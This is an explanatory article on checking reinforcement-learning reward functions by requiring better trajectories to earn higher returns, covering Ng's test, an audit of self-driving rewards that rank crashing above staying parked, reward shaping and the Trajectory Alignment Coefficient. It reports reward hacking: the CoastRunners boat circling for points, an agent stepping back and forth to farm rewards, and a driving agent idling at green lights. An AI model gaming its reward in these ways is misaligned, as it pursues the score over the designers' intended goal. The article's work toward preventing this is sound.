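# Testing reward functions by requiring some trajectories to score higher than others

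## What an ordering constraint on returns is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying things out and collecting numerical rewards. The agent's designers choose the rule that assigns the rewards, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most. If the rule is wrong, a good algorithm will find behaviour that is wrong in the same way, so it makes sense to check the rule before training. One simple check uses behaviours that people can already rank, such as a boat that finishes its race and a boat that does not. The designer calculates how much reward each would collect and makes sure that the better one collects more.

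### From rewards to returns

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state of the environment, it sets the probability of each available action. Running a policy from the start of a task to its end produces a trajectory, the complete sequence of states and actions. A segment is a part of a trajectory and may stop before the task ends. A reward function gives a number to each step, usually on the basis of the state, the action and the state that follows. Many tasks also have a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. If the reward at step t is r(t), the return of a trajectory τ is

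G(τ) = γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·r(3) + …

and with γ = 1 it is a plain sum. (Many authors leave the first reward undiscounted, which changes the size of every return by the same factor and alters no ranking.) The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over the trajectories the policy might produce.

A reward function and a discount factor together put trajectories in an order, from the highest return to the lowest, as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) set out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. People have an order too, at least for some pairs. An ordering constraint takes one such pair and requires the returns to agree with the people:

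G(better trajectory) > G(worse trajectory)

The constraints a designer collects for a task form the constraint set, and a reward function passes if it satisfies all of them. The two trajectories in a pair should begin in the same state, since otherwise one may have a higher return only because it had an easier start.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), who audited published rewards for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, explain that working with pairs helps because people are bad at giving trajectories consistent numerical scores but often find it easy to say which of two is better. A single violated inequality shows that the reward function is flawed. It doesn't measure how bad the flaw is, although a violation is clearly serious when everybody strongly prefers the trajectory with the lower return.

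The test compares returns rather than single-step rewards because rewards that look sensible at every step can still add up to a return that favors the wrong behavior. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe a grid where the agent should reach a goal cell as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step works because the return is then minus the time taken. A reward of +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move fails because the agent can step away and back indefinitely, collecting another +1 each time. The mistake is easy to make. In a user study that Knox reports, 83% of expert participants designed rewards by ordering states by desirability, and the experts reasoned poorly about how reward would accumulate.

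### Hand-written, machine-written and learned rewards

The test needs only a number for each trajectory, so the reward function can come from any source. Most hand-written rewards are weighted formulas. For example, the standard reward for Lunar Lander, a widely used simulated landing task, is a weighted sum of eight features (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*). A machine-written reward is code that a language model drafts from a description of the task. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) points out that this approach still depends on human domain knowledge and typically needs a lot of feedback from training runs to produce good code. A learned reward, or reward model, is usually a neural network fitted to data, most often to people's comparisons of behaviour.

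Learned rewards need a closer look, because they already start from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. They then fitted a network to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If R(A) is the sum of the network's rewards over segment A, the model sets

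P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73% and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. They also assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. *PrefO2O* (2026) still combines Bradley-Terry with a cross-entropy loss.

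A reward model fitted to comparisons in this way can still fail an ordering test on some of them. Suppose that it gives the right answer a probability of 51% on one pair and 49% on another. The training losses are nearly equal, at about 0.67 and 0.71, but the first pair passes the ordering test and the second fails. Training also minimises the total loss over all pairs, and the lowest total may leave some pairs in the wrong order, especially if the labels contradict each other. Training allows this because the model treats labels as noisy evidence, but an ordering constraint requires the labelled order to hold.

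The choice of pairs also matters. Good performance on the comparisons used to train the network mainly shows that the fitting worked, which is why Christiano and colleagues held back a share of the data (1/e, or about 37%) to validate each of their networks. Whole trajectories are a harder test than new clips, because an error too small to matter in a two-second clip can add up when the network repeats it over thousands of steps.

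### A boat that circles

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. If the return is the game score, a constraint requiring a finished race to have a higher return than circling in the lagoon would have failed.

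Whether a reward function satisfies an ordering constraint can depend on the discount factor. Suppose a boat can earn 130 by finishing its race at step 100, which ends the episode, or 5 every 10 steps by circling until the episode ends at step 300. Finishing is the better behaviour, so the constraint requires it to have the higher return. Without discounting, circling earns 30 payments of 5, or 150 in total, which is more than the 130 for finishing, so the reward function fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for finishing is worth about 47.6 and the 30 payments are together worth about 45.0, so the same reward function passes.

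| Discount factor | Return for finishing | Return for circling | Finishing > circling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 130 | 150 | fails |
| 0.999 | 117.6 | 128.9 | fails |
| 0.99 | 47.6 | 45.0 | passes |
| 0.98 | 17.2 | 22.3 | fails |

With little discounting, circling scores higher because it goes on for longer. At a discount factor of 0.98, it scores higher because the prize has shrunk to about an eighth of its original value by step 100, while the first three rewards for circling, at steps 10, 20 and 30, keep about 82%, 67% and 55% of theirs. The test passes at 0.99, between these two failures, and this would be hard to guess from the reward function alone.

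The horizon, meaning the number of steps an episode may last, also matters. If the undiscounted episode stopped at step 250, circling would earn 125 and the constraint would hold. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon hardly matters, since even endless circling would earn only about 47.3. Checking the constraint therefore always tests the reward function together with the rest of the problem specification. Knox and colleagues include in that specification the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the duration of a time step. A designer should set all of them before computing any return.

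In practice there are often two discount factors, as Knox explains in his slides. One is part of the problem and determines how to score a policy. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually 0.99 or lower in the deep reinforcement learning papers that Knox has seen, which makes learning more stable but moves it further from the real objective. For tasks that end, Knox recommends no discounting in the problem, partly because people do not judge outcomes by exponential discounting. If the boat's designer follows this advice but trains with 0.99, the algorithm's returns favour finishing, the boat may well finish, and the fault stays hidden until somebody raises the setting to 0.999. It seems prudent to run the test with both discount factors.

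### Strict and non-strict constraints

A strict constraint requires the better trajectory to have the higher return. A non-strict constraint (≥ in place of >) also allows a tie. The difference matters because a reward function that assigns zero reward to everything satisfies every non-strict constraint but no strict one.

In the invented boat example, the two behaviours tie if the undiscounted episode stops at step 260, when circling has earned exactly 130. Maximising return then favours neither behaviour, so what the boat does depends on chance details of training. Ties are common where rewards are rare, because two different failures can both earn nothing. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) use the strict form, calling a reward function human-aligned only if it gives the preferred trajectory a strictly higher return in every labelled pair.

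Sometimes neither trajectory should score higher than the other. People in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could mark two clips as equally good, and *PrefO2O* also has a label for indifference. An indifferent label should not become a strict constraint in either direction. Requiring exactly equal returns is not much better, because rounding alone can break the equality. A designer might instead accept any difference below some small tolerance or leave the pair out.

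It is also possible that no reward function of the chosen kind can satisfy the whole set of constraints, in which case adjusting the weights will not help. For example, a Markov reward function depends only on the current step, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that there are orderings of trajectories that no such function can capture.

### Ng's test, and the habit of training and watching

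An early form of the ordering test comes from Andrew Ng, who taught it at Stanford as a way to debug a helicopter that had learned to fly badly. Ng calls it the "Optimization Verification test" in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) and introduces it with speech recognition. A recogniser has a function that scores sentences and a search algorithm that looks for the highest-scoring one. When the output is wrong, an engineer computes the score of the correct sentence. If that score is higher than the output's, the search missed a better answer and needs work. If it is equal or lower, the scoring function is at fault.

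For the helicopter, the reward function takes the place of the scoring function and the learning algorithm takes the place of the search. The task is to land with the engine off, and the agent's landings are bumpier and look less safe than a human pilot's. The engineer compares the return of the human's trajectory with that of the agent's. If the human's return is higher, the reward function ranks the pair correctly and the fault is in the learning algorithm; otherwise the fault is in the reward function. The human's flight only has to be better than the agent's, not the best possible. The constraint is strict, so a tie also counts as a fault in the reward function. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, add a third possible fault, which the engineer should rule out beforehand: if the helicopter flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is wrong.

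When Ng's test points to a fault in the learning algorithm, it shows only that the reward function orders that one pair of trajectories correctly. Suppose that the invented boat, early in training and without discounting, drifts about and earns 20. A human who finishes earns 130, so the test points to the learning algorithm. The engineer improves the algorithm, and the boat starts to circle for 150. The reward function was faulty all along, but the comparison with the human reveals this only once the boat earns more by circling than the human does by finishing.

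Most designers write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the reward and train again, rather than beginning with comparisons of this kind. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners that Knox reports, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by such trial and error. Every change needs a new training run, and the method doesn't separate the effects of the reward from those of the algorithm, which Ng's test does separate. Bad behaviour may come from either, and good behaviour may be partly due to luck with the algorithm's settings. In the user study in Knox's slides, where an agent must find food and water in a small simulated world, 68% of participants fitted their reward function too closely to the conditions in which they tried it out. One of them tried a reward function that scored 138,092 on average with one standard algorithm, but chose another that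 scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. An ordering test involves no learning algorithm, so it cannot go wrong in this way.

Watching a trained agent does have the advantage of revealing behaviour nobody had thought of. A designer would be unlikely to anticipate the CoastRunners lagoon, for example. Knox and colleagues suggest altering the trajectory that contains the bad behaviour as little as possible to remove it, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole, and the designer can add the pair to the constraint set.

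## Driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues ran an ordering test on published driving research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, all from leading venues, and worked out the full problem specification, including the reward function, for 10 of them. They could estimate the return of a whole drive for nine of those 10. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

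The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the audit describes an earlier generation of driving rewards. It first appeared in 2021, and Knox and colleagues published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

### Three drives on paper

The test uses three trajectories, in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway, stays parked, or reaches its destination. Knox and colleagues use only comparisons on which everyone affected would agree, and few would dispute that arriving is better than staying parked, or that staying parked is better than crashing.

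The auditors could estimate returns without driving or simulating the routes. They needed only the reward formula and a few facts about the task, such as the length of the route, a typical speed, the duration of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. According to Knox's slides, nine of the ten papers left out details of the problem specification, which the auditors then obtained by writing to the papers' authors. Knox speculates that such gaps are a sign that the researchers did not treat reward design as critical to the project.

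The returns are estimates, and assuming a different speed or route would change them. But for some formulas, the ranking hardly depends on such assumptions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published one in 2017 together with CARLA, a driving simulator that many later papers use. Their formula adds 1 for every unit of distance gained towards the goal and 0.05 for every km/h of speed gained. It also penalizes collision damage, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but with a weight of only two millionths. The gains and losses in speed cancel out once the car stops. The crashed car's return is therefore about half the length of the route, while the parked car's is 0.

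A reward function from Wang and colleagues (2020) gives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for either a collision or running out of time. A parked car runs out of time, so it receives the same final penalty as a crashed one. Until then, it also loses reward at every step for not driving at the reference speed.

Min and colleagues (2019) add (v − 40)/40 to the reward at each step, where v is the speed in km/h, and subtract 10 for a collision. At 80 km/h, the car receives 1 per step, so ten steps at that speed offset the collision penalty.

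One of the two reward functions that passed comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections. The function subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the far side. A car would have to stand still for roughly 1,000 steps before its return fell to that of a crashed car, so the function passes only if episodes end before then.

### From an ordering to kilometres per collision

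A reward function can rank the three drives correctly and still tolerate too much risk. In an example from Knox's slides, arriving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives on 90% of its drives and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the return for staying parked, although nobody would want a car that crashes that often.

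Knox and colleagues measure this tolerance by looking for the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Call the crash A, the parked car B and the arrival C. A policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes is level with the parked car when

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

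At this point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. If a trip is L kilometres long, each completed trip adds L kilometres and the crash adds half of L, because it happens halfway. So

kilometres per collision = L × (p/(1 − p) + ½)

Suppose that arriving is worth 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −1,000, and that the trip is 10 km long. Then p = 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909, and the car completes 10 trips for every crash. It drives 100 km on those trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, or 105 km per collision. This reward function therefore ranks a car that crashes every 106 km above one that stays parked, even though the penalty for crashing is ten times the reward for arriving.

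| Return for crashing | p at the indifference point | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.333 | 10 |
| −1,000 | 0.909 | 105 |
| −10,000 | 0.990 | 1,005 |
| −5,000,000 | 0.99998 | about 500,000 |

All four rows pass the ordering test. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between collisions needs a crash penalty of about 5 million if the other returns stay the same.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the kilometres per collision of several groups of American drivers, the least safe of which was legally drunk 16 to 17 year olds. None of the nine reward functions has an indifference point as high as the estimate for that group. The seven that failed the ordering test have no indifference point, because the equation gives a negative p. Under those seven, even a policy that crashes halfway through every trip has a higher return than staying parked.

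The other two did not come close. If the penalty for each step is ignored, the numbers from Isele and colleagues give 10 crossings for every crash, and including it lowers the figure further. A crossing is also a very short trip, so this amounts to few kilometres. For LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues, Knox and colleagues report p = 0.9617, or about 25 completed trips for every crash. (Their appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for this system, which does not fit that p. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

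An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. Under any of the rewards in the table, a car that can complete every trip safely earns more than one that sometimes crashes. The tolerance matters when being safe means giving something up, for example when the car could save time by pulling into a gap that is slightly too small, or when it hasn't yet learned to drive well and would do better to stay parked. The measure also treats all collisions alike, so scraping a bumper counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

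Learning software can undo a heavy penalty without anyone noticing. Some implementations clip rewards, limiting them to a fixed range. A warning about this in Knox's slides uses the example of a collision at −1,000,000 and an arrival at +1. If rewards are clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the collision counts as −1. On the 10 km trip, the tolerance then goes from about one collision per 10 million km to one per 15 km. An ordering test should therefore use the returns that the algorithm receives after any clipping.

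### Shaping rewards that change the order

Many of the terms in these formulas are there to help the agent learn. Adding rewards as hints about how to behave, on top of the reward for the outcome itself, is called reward shaping. Typical hints reward the agent for staying near the centre of the lane or keeping a distance from other vehicles. In Knox's count, 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Eight of the papers that he and his colleagues examined in full used it, but none of the eight kept the hints separate from the true reward or used a recognised method to make sure that they did no harm. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one mentioned that it could have bad effects.

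Reward shaping is unsafe when it can change which policy is best. A toy driving example in Knox's slides shows how it can also violate the constraint that staying parked should score higher than crashing. The car gets +1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. The progress rewards are meant to lead the car to its destination, but the car keeps them even if it never arrives.

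Potential-based shaping solves this problem by taking back the shaping rewards when the episode ends. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Suppose the toy drive has no discounting, and the potential is the number of steps of progress so far, set to 0 whenever an episode ends. The car still collects +1 four times, but when it crashes, the potential falls from 4 to 0 and it loses all 4 points. With the crash penalty, its return is −1, below the parked car's 0.

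A car that arrives loses its progress rewards in the same way, so the designer has to add a separate reward for arriving. This is useful because the ranking then depends on the outcome. In general, the added terms along a trajectory sum to minus the potential of the starting state. Two trajectories that start in the same state therefore receive the same total adjustment and keep their order.

Knox points out that people often overlook the method's assumptions. In the toy drive, for example, the order is right only because the potential returns to 0 at the end of the episode. If the potential stayed at 4 after the crash, the car would keep its points and the return would be 3 again. Knox also lists another approach, fading out the shaping during training so that only the true reward is left at the end.

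He recommends first writing an aligned reward function without shaping, then adding the hints as a second function if the agent needs help. The designer can plot the two totals separately during training to see whether the true return is rising or only the shaped one. Ordering constraints then apply to the unshaped function, though it makes sense to check the sum as well, since the agent is trained to increase it.

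### Removing one behaviour from a recorded drive

Comparing a crash with a parked car tests for a fault that anyone could anticipate. For faults that appear only during training, the designer can compare the agent's drive with a minimally edited copy that lacks only the bad behaviour, as Knox and colleagues suggest.

A later driving paper contains a good candidate for this kind of test. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a widely used driving agent, with its original reward function. The reward includes a term for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target is 0, so a car waiting there collects the full amount for that term at every step. They found that the agent sometimes learned to stay put when the light turned green, because the green phase was short and another long red one would follow. In many training runs the agent eventually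 stopped doing this, but the trained cars still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

This becomes an ordering constraint if we change only the moment of departure and require the edited drive to score higher than the recorded one. In an invented example, the green phase lasts 10 steps and the following red phase 60. The speed term is worth 1 per step at the right speed, which at a red light means standing still, and 0 for standing still at a green light. In the recorded drive, the car waits through both phases and then drives to its destination. In the edited drive, it leaves as soon as the light turns green and drives the rest of the route in the same way. Without discounting, the recorded drive scores 60 points higher because of the extra red phase, so the constraint fails.

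Keeping the change small makes the cause clear. If the designer compared the recorded drive with a skilled human's, the two might also differ in steering, braking and distance from other cars. The human's drive could then have the higher return for one of these reasons, and the designer would miss the fault at the traffic light.

In traffic, however, a small edit can have large effects. A car that leaves 70 steps earlier meets different vehicles at the next junction, so the designer has to either assume the rest of the drive stays the same or run the edited version in a simulator. The method also depends on somebody first noticing the bad behaviour.

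A failed pair gives the designer a specific error to fix. If the reward is a weighted sum, the pair's required ordering is a linear constraint on the weights. Scores such as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measure how much of a reward function's ranking is sound, which a single failed pair does not show.

### Will a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

The obvious way to fix the crash ranking is to make the penalty much larger, but many practitioners would object that the car would then learn never to move. Early in training, an agent drives almost at random and crashes often. If every crash carries a penalty in the millions, the agent first learns to avoid moving, and it may settle on standing still before it learns that careful driving leads to a reward.

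The concern still affects how people design rewards. Jaeger and colleagues keep their collision penalty small so that, early in training, the agent does not lose reward for starting to drive. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that a car may learn to stay still if progress has the lowest weight in the reward formula.

Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with learning, and that a designer who lowers the penalty to get the car moving has changed the task. According to the human ranking that the test relies on, an agent that crashes on every second trip should stay parked, so a reward function that puts parking first at that stage is right. The agent needs a way to become a better driver. Knox's slides cite Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and advise putting knowledge about how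 to behave in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of future reward. For example, a designer could start with a policy that imitates human drivers and already crashes rarely.

The reply is convincing about what the reward function should express, but it does not make training easier. Trial and error probably explains part of the pattern in the audit. Eight of the papers' authors told Knox and his colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. A designer who works this way and sees a car that stays parked will probably reduce the crash penalty until the car moves.

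Jaeger and colleagues' own reward function is a useful case for judging how much the wrong ranking matters. It gives up to 100 points for completing the route, in proportion to the distance covered. Breaking a softer rule, such as the speed limit, reduces the points being earned at that moment, and a collision ends the episode with a penalty of 1. A crash halfway along an otherwise clean drive therefore earns 49 points, while staying parked earns 0, so this reward function fails the test as clearly as the older ones. Any crash after the first 1% of an otherwise clean drive has a higher return than staying parked.

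The agent trained on this reward nevertheless drives much better than its predecessor. On a set of long simulated routes, it reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles was 0.36 instead of 2.42. Much of the gain came from training on 30 times as much data as earlier work, which the reward made possible. When Jaeger and colleagues processed data in larger batches using Roach's reward, learning collapsed and the car stopped driving on many routes, even though that reward has no enormous crash penalty.

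The faulty ranking did so little damage partly because the highest-scoring drive is still the right one. A clean arrival earns 100 points, and a car that crashes loses the rest of the route. The details of the ranking matter more when a clean arrival is impossible. If an obstacle blocks the road halfway, a car that waits there keeps its 50 points and one that drives into the obstacle has 49, so the reward function ranks this pair correctly.

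It would still tolerate extreme risk to get past. If the only way forward were a dangerous gap, with 50 points for getting through and −1 for crashing, taking the gap would have a higher expected return than staying parked unless the chance of a crash was above 98%. If a safe gap opened later, waiting for it would be better. Jaeger and colleagues' reward has no term for speed of arrival, so any urgency comes from the discount factor.

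### Driving rewards since the audit

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) reviewed the driving literature again and found that most papers still simply added their reward terms together. The only methods they found for validating a reward function were the eight sanity checks from Knox and colleagues' audit, which include comparing preference orderings. They consider these checks hard to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and call for an automatic method. Their example is the check for whether a reward function encourages undesired behaviour, which is open-ended, whereas comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

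Some reward functions still fail this calculation. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the car 1.5 for each unit of distance along the lane and subtracts 5 for a collision. The distance reward cancels the collision penalty after about 3.3 units, even without the additional reward for speed. If the units are metres, that is shorter than a typical car.

In 2025, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues used the audit as the starting point for a new reward function. They were concerned that a car waiting behind an obstacle would keep losing reward until a collision scored higher than more waiting. Their function gives no penalty when an episode ends because time runs out. It penalizes collisions more at higher speeds, and it subtracts reward when the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles, so the car starts losing reward before it hits anything.

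In tests at simulated intersections without traffic lights, 19.6% of drives ended in a collision in lighter traffic and 38.8% in the heaviest, down from 42.5% and 61.9% with a version that rewarded only progress and obeying traffic rules. Almost no drives ran out of time, so removing the penalty for waiting did not make the car stay still. The collision rates are still very high compared with a human driver's.

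Even this formula slightly penalizes waiting. One term subtracts reward when the car is not travelling at the desired speed, and with the parameters that Abouelazm and colleagues list, a stationary car loses 0.125 per step. The gentlest possible collision carries a penalty of 25. Without discounting, 200 steps of waiting lose as much reward as this collision, and the penalty for being close to the obstacle could make waiting even worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the speed penalty could never total more than 12.5, so waiting would still be better if only that term were counted. Whether the car behind the obstacle should wait therefore depends on the time limit and the discount factor as well as the formula.

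Some newer reward terms could make staying parked score too high. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car collects this bonus for the whole episode. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, arriving is worth 50 and ends the episode at step 200, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. Arriving then returns 70, while staying parked returns 100. This reward correctly ranks staying parked above crashing, but it gives the car no incentive to leave, so the constraint set should also require arriving to score higher than staying parked.

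## Scoring partial agreement with a human ranking

A reward function fails the ordering test whether it gets one of 60 comparisons wrong or 50. To choose between two faulty reward functions, or to tell whether the latest change helped, a designer needs to know how much of each ranking is right. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It runs from −1, when the returns reverse every human preference, to 1, when they reproduce them all. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues worked out its mathematical properties and tested it with practitioners.

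### Counting pairs

TAC applies Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 that measures the agreement between two rankings. A person first goes through a number of pairs and says which trajectory in each is better, or that neither is. The designer then computes the returns for the same pairs and makes four counts:

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the returns put in the same order.
- Q is the number that they put in opposite orders.
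- X₀ is the number where the person has a preference but the returns are equal.
- Y₀ is the number where the person is indifferent but the returns differ.

The score is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Without ties, TAC is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a TAC of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order. A tie lowers TAC less than a reversal does. Suppose the person has a preference in all six pairs. If the returns agree on five and reverse the sixth, TAC is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the returns tie on the sixth pair instead, TAC is 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. TAC is undefined for a reward function that assigns zero to everything, because P, Q and Y₀ are all zero and the formula divides by zero.

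The person can skip pairs that are hard to compare. But the formula assumes that their judgements are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### One wrong pair in six

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the driving example from Knox's slides, where arriving returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and crashing returns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing returns 4 on average. They treat the gamble as a trajectory distribution, meaning a set of trajectories with a probability for each, and rank it by its expected return alongside the three single trajectories, which gives six pairs.

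| Pair | Person's choice | Higher return | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive or gamble | arrive | arrive (10 > 4) | yes |
| Arrive or stay parked | arrive | arrive (10 > 0) | yes |
| Arrive or crash | arrive | arrive (10 > −50) | yes |
| Gamble or stay parked | stay parked | gamble (4 > 0) | no |
| Gamble or crash | gamble | gamble (4 > −50) | yes |
| Stay parked or crash | stay parked | stay parked (0 > −50) | yes |

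With P = 5, Q = 1 and no ties, TAC is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6), or about 0.67.

The one wrong pair is dangerous because the reward ranks a car that crashes on every tenth drive above a car that stays parked. TAC weights every pair equally, so a much less dangerous mistake can produce the same score. If staying parked returned 12 and the other returns stayed the same, the only wrong pair would be arriving and staying parked. TAC would again be 0.67, but a car trained on this reward would have a reason never to leave, which would make it useless rather than dangerous. A designer with two candidates at 0.67 therefore has to check which pairs are wrong.

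The size of an error doesn't affect TAC either. In the original example, TAC is 0.67 for any crash return between 0 and −90. Just below −90, the gamble's expected return becomes negative and TAC jumps to 1. But with a crash return of −91, a car that crashes on 9% of its drives still has an expected return of about 0.9, higher than the parked car's 0. The set's only gamble has a crash rate of 10%, so a designer who cares about lower crash rates needs to add gambles with those rates.

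### Shaping and the starting state

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so adding it should not change the score of a reward function. Whether it does depends on where the trajectories start. With Φ for the potential and the first reward undiscounted, as it is in Muslimani and colleagues' definition, the additions over the first three steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

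Everything in the middle cancels. After N steps the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing, so

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

Two trajectories from the same starting state lose the same amount, so they keep their order. A trajectory distribution loses the average potential of its starting states. Two distributions lose the same amount if they share a start-state distribution, meaning that any given state has the same probability of being the starting point in both.

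Shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories that start in different states. Suppose one trajectory has a return of 10 and another has a return of 7. A potential of 5 at the first start state and 0 at the second changes these returns to 5 and 7. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such a potential exists for any two trajectory distributions with different start-state distributions. It is zero except on the states where the preferred distribution is more likely to start, and there it is large enough to cancel that distribution's advantage in return. TAC is therefore guaranteed to stay the same under every shaping only if the two distributions in each pair have the same start-state distribution.

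The proof assumes an infinite horizon, but most experiments have a finite one. In the task Muslimani and colleagues use, episodes last 200 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, about 13% of the last state's potential remains in the return. If two trajectories end in states whose potentials differ by 10, shaping changes the difference between their returns by about 1.3, which is enough to reverse the ranking of a close pair. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, as in the toy drive, removes this effect.

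The score also stays the same if a designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the score with an infinite horizon, where a bonus of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99 raise every return by 100. It can change the score when episodes differ in length, because a parked car may collect the bonus for longer than one that reaches its destination. If that changes which behaviour is best, TAC ought to change too.

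### A small task that experts get wrong

The test task for TAC was Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it is hungry whenever it did not eat in the previous step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The numbers 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, express the aim exactly.

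In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could on this task. Knox's slides report the same user study. The first 12 participants had a larger grid, which Booth and colleagues shrank after watching them struggle. Of all participants, 97% added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the four plain numbers. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real aim. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed this check when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

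One participant submitted rewards of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which work when the food and water are in adjacent corners but not when they are in opposite ones. As a rough ordering test, suppose the corners are nine steps apart, and an agent walks from the water to the food, eats for six steps until it gets thirsty, and walks back. Over these 24 steps it earns about 9 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 − 9 × 0.05, or 10.05. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking never eats, but it is thirsty only about one step in ten. It therefore earns about 0.445 per step, or 10.7 over 24 steps. If the corners are only three steps apart, the round trip takes 12 steps and earns 7.35, compared with 5.3 for staying at the water, so the better behaviour has the higher return.

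Booth and colleagues also examined how rankings of reward functions change with the settings used to train agents on them. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for a version of the task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and each time ranked the reward functions by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings was 0.07, which means that, leaving ties aside, they agreed on about 53.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Across pairs of learning algorithms, tested on 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

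TAC involves no training, so of these settings only the discount factor can affect it.

### Twelve trajectories or 1,200

If the trajectories used to compute TAC all come from one part of the task, the score cannot reveal a fault elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. They suggest taking them from agents partly trained on different reward functions, or from human demonstrations.

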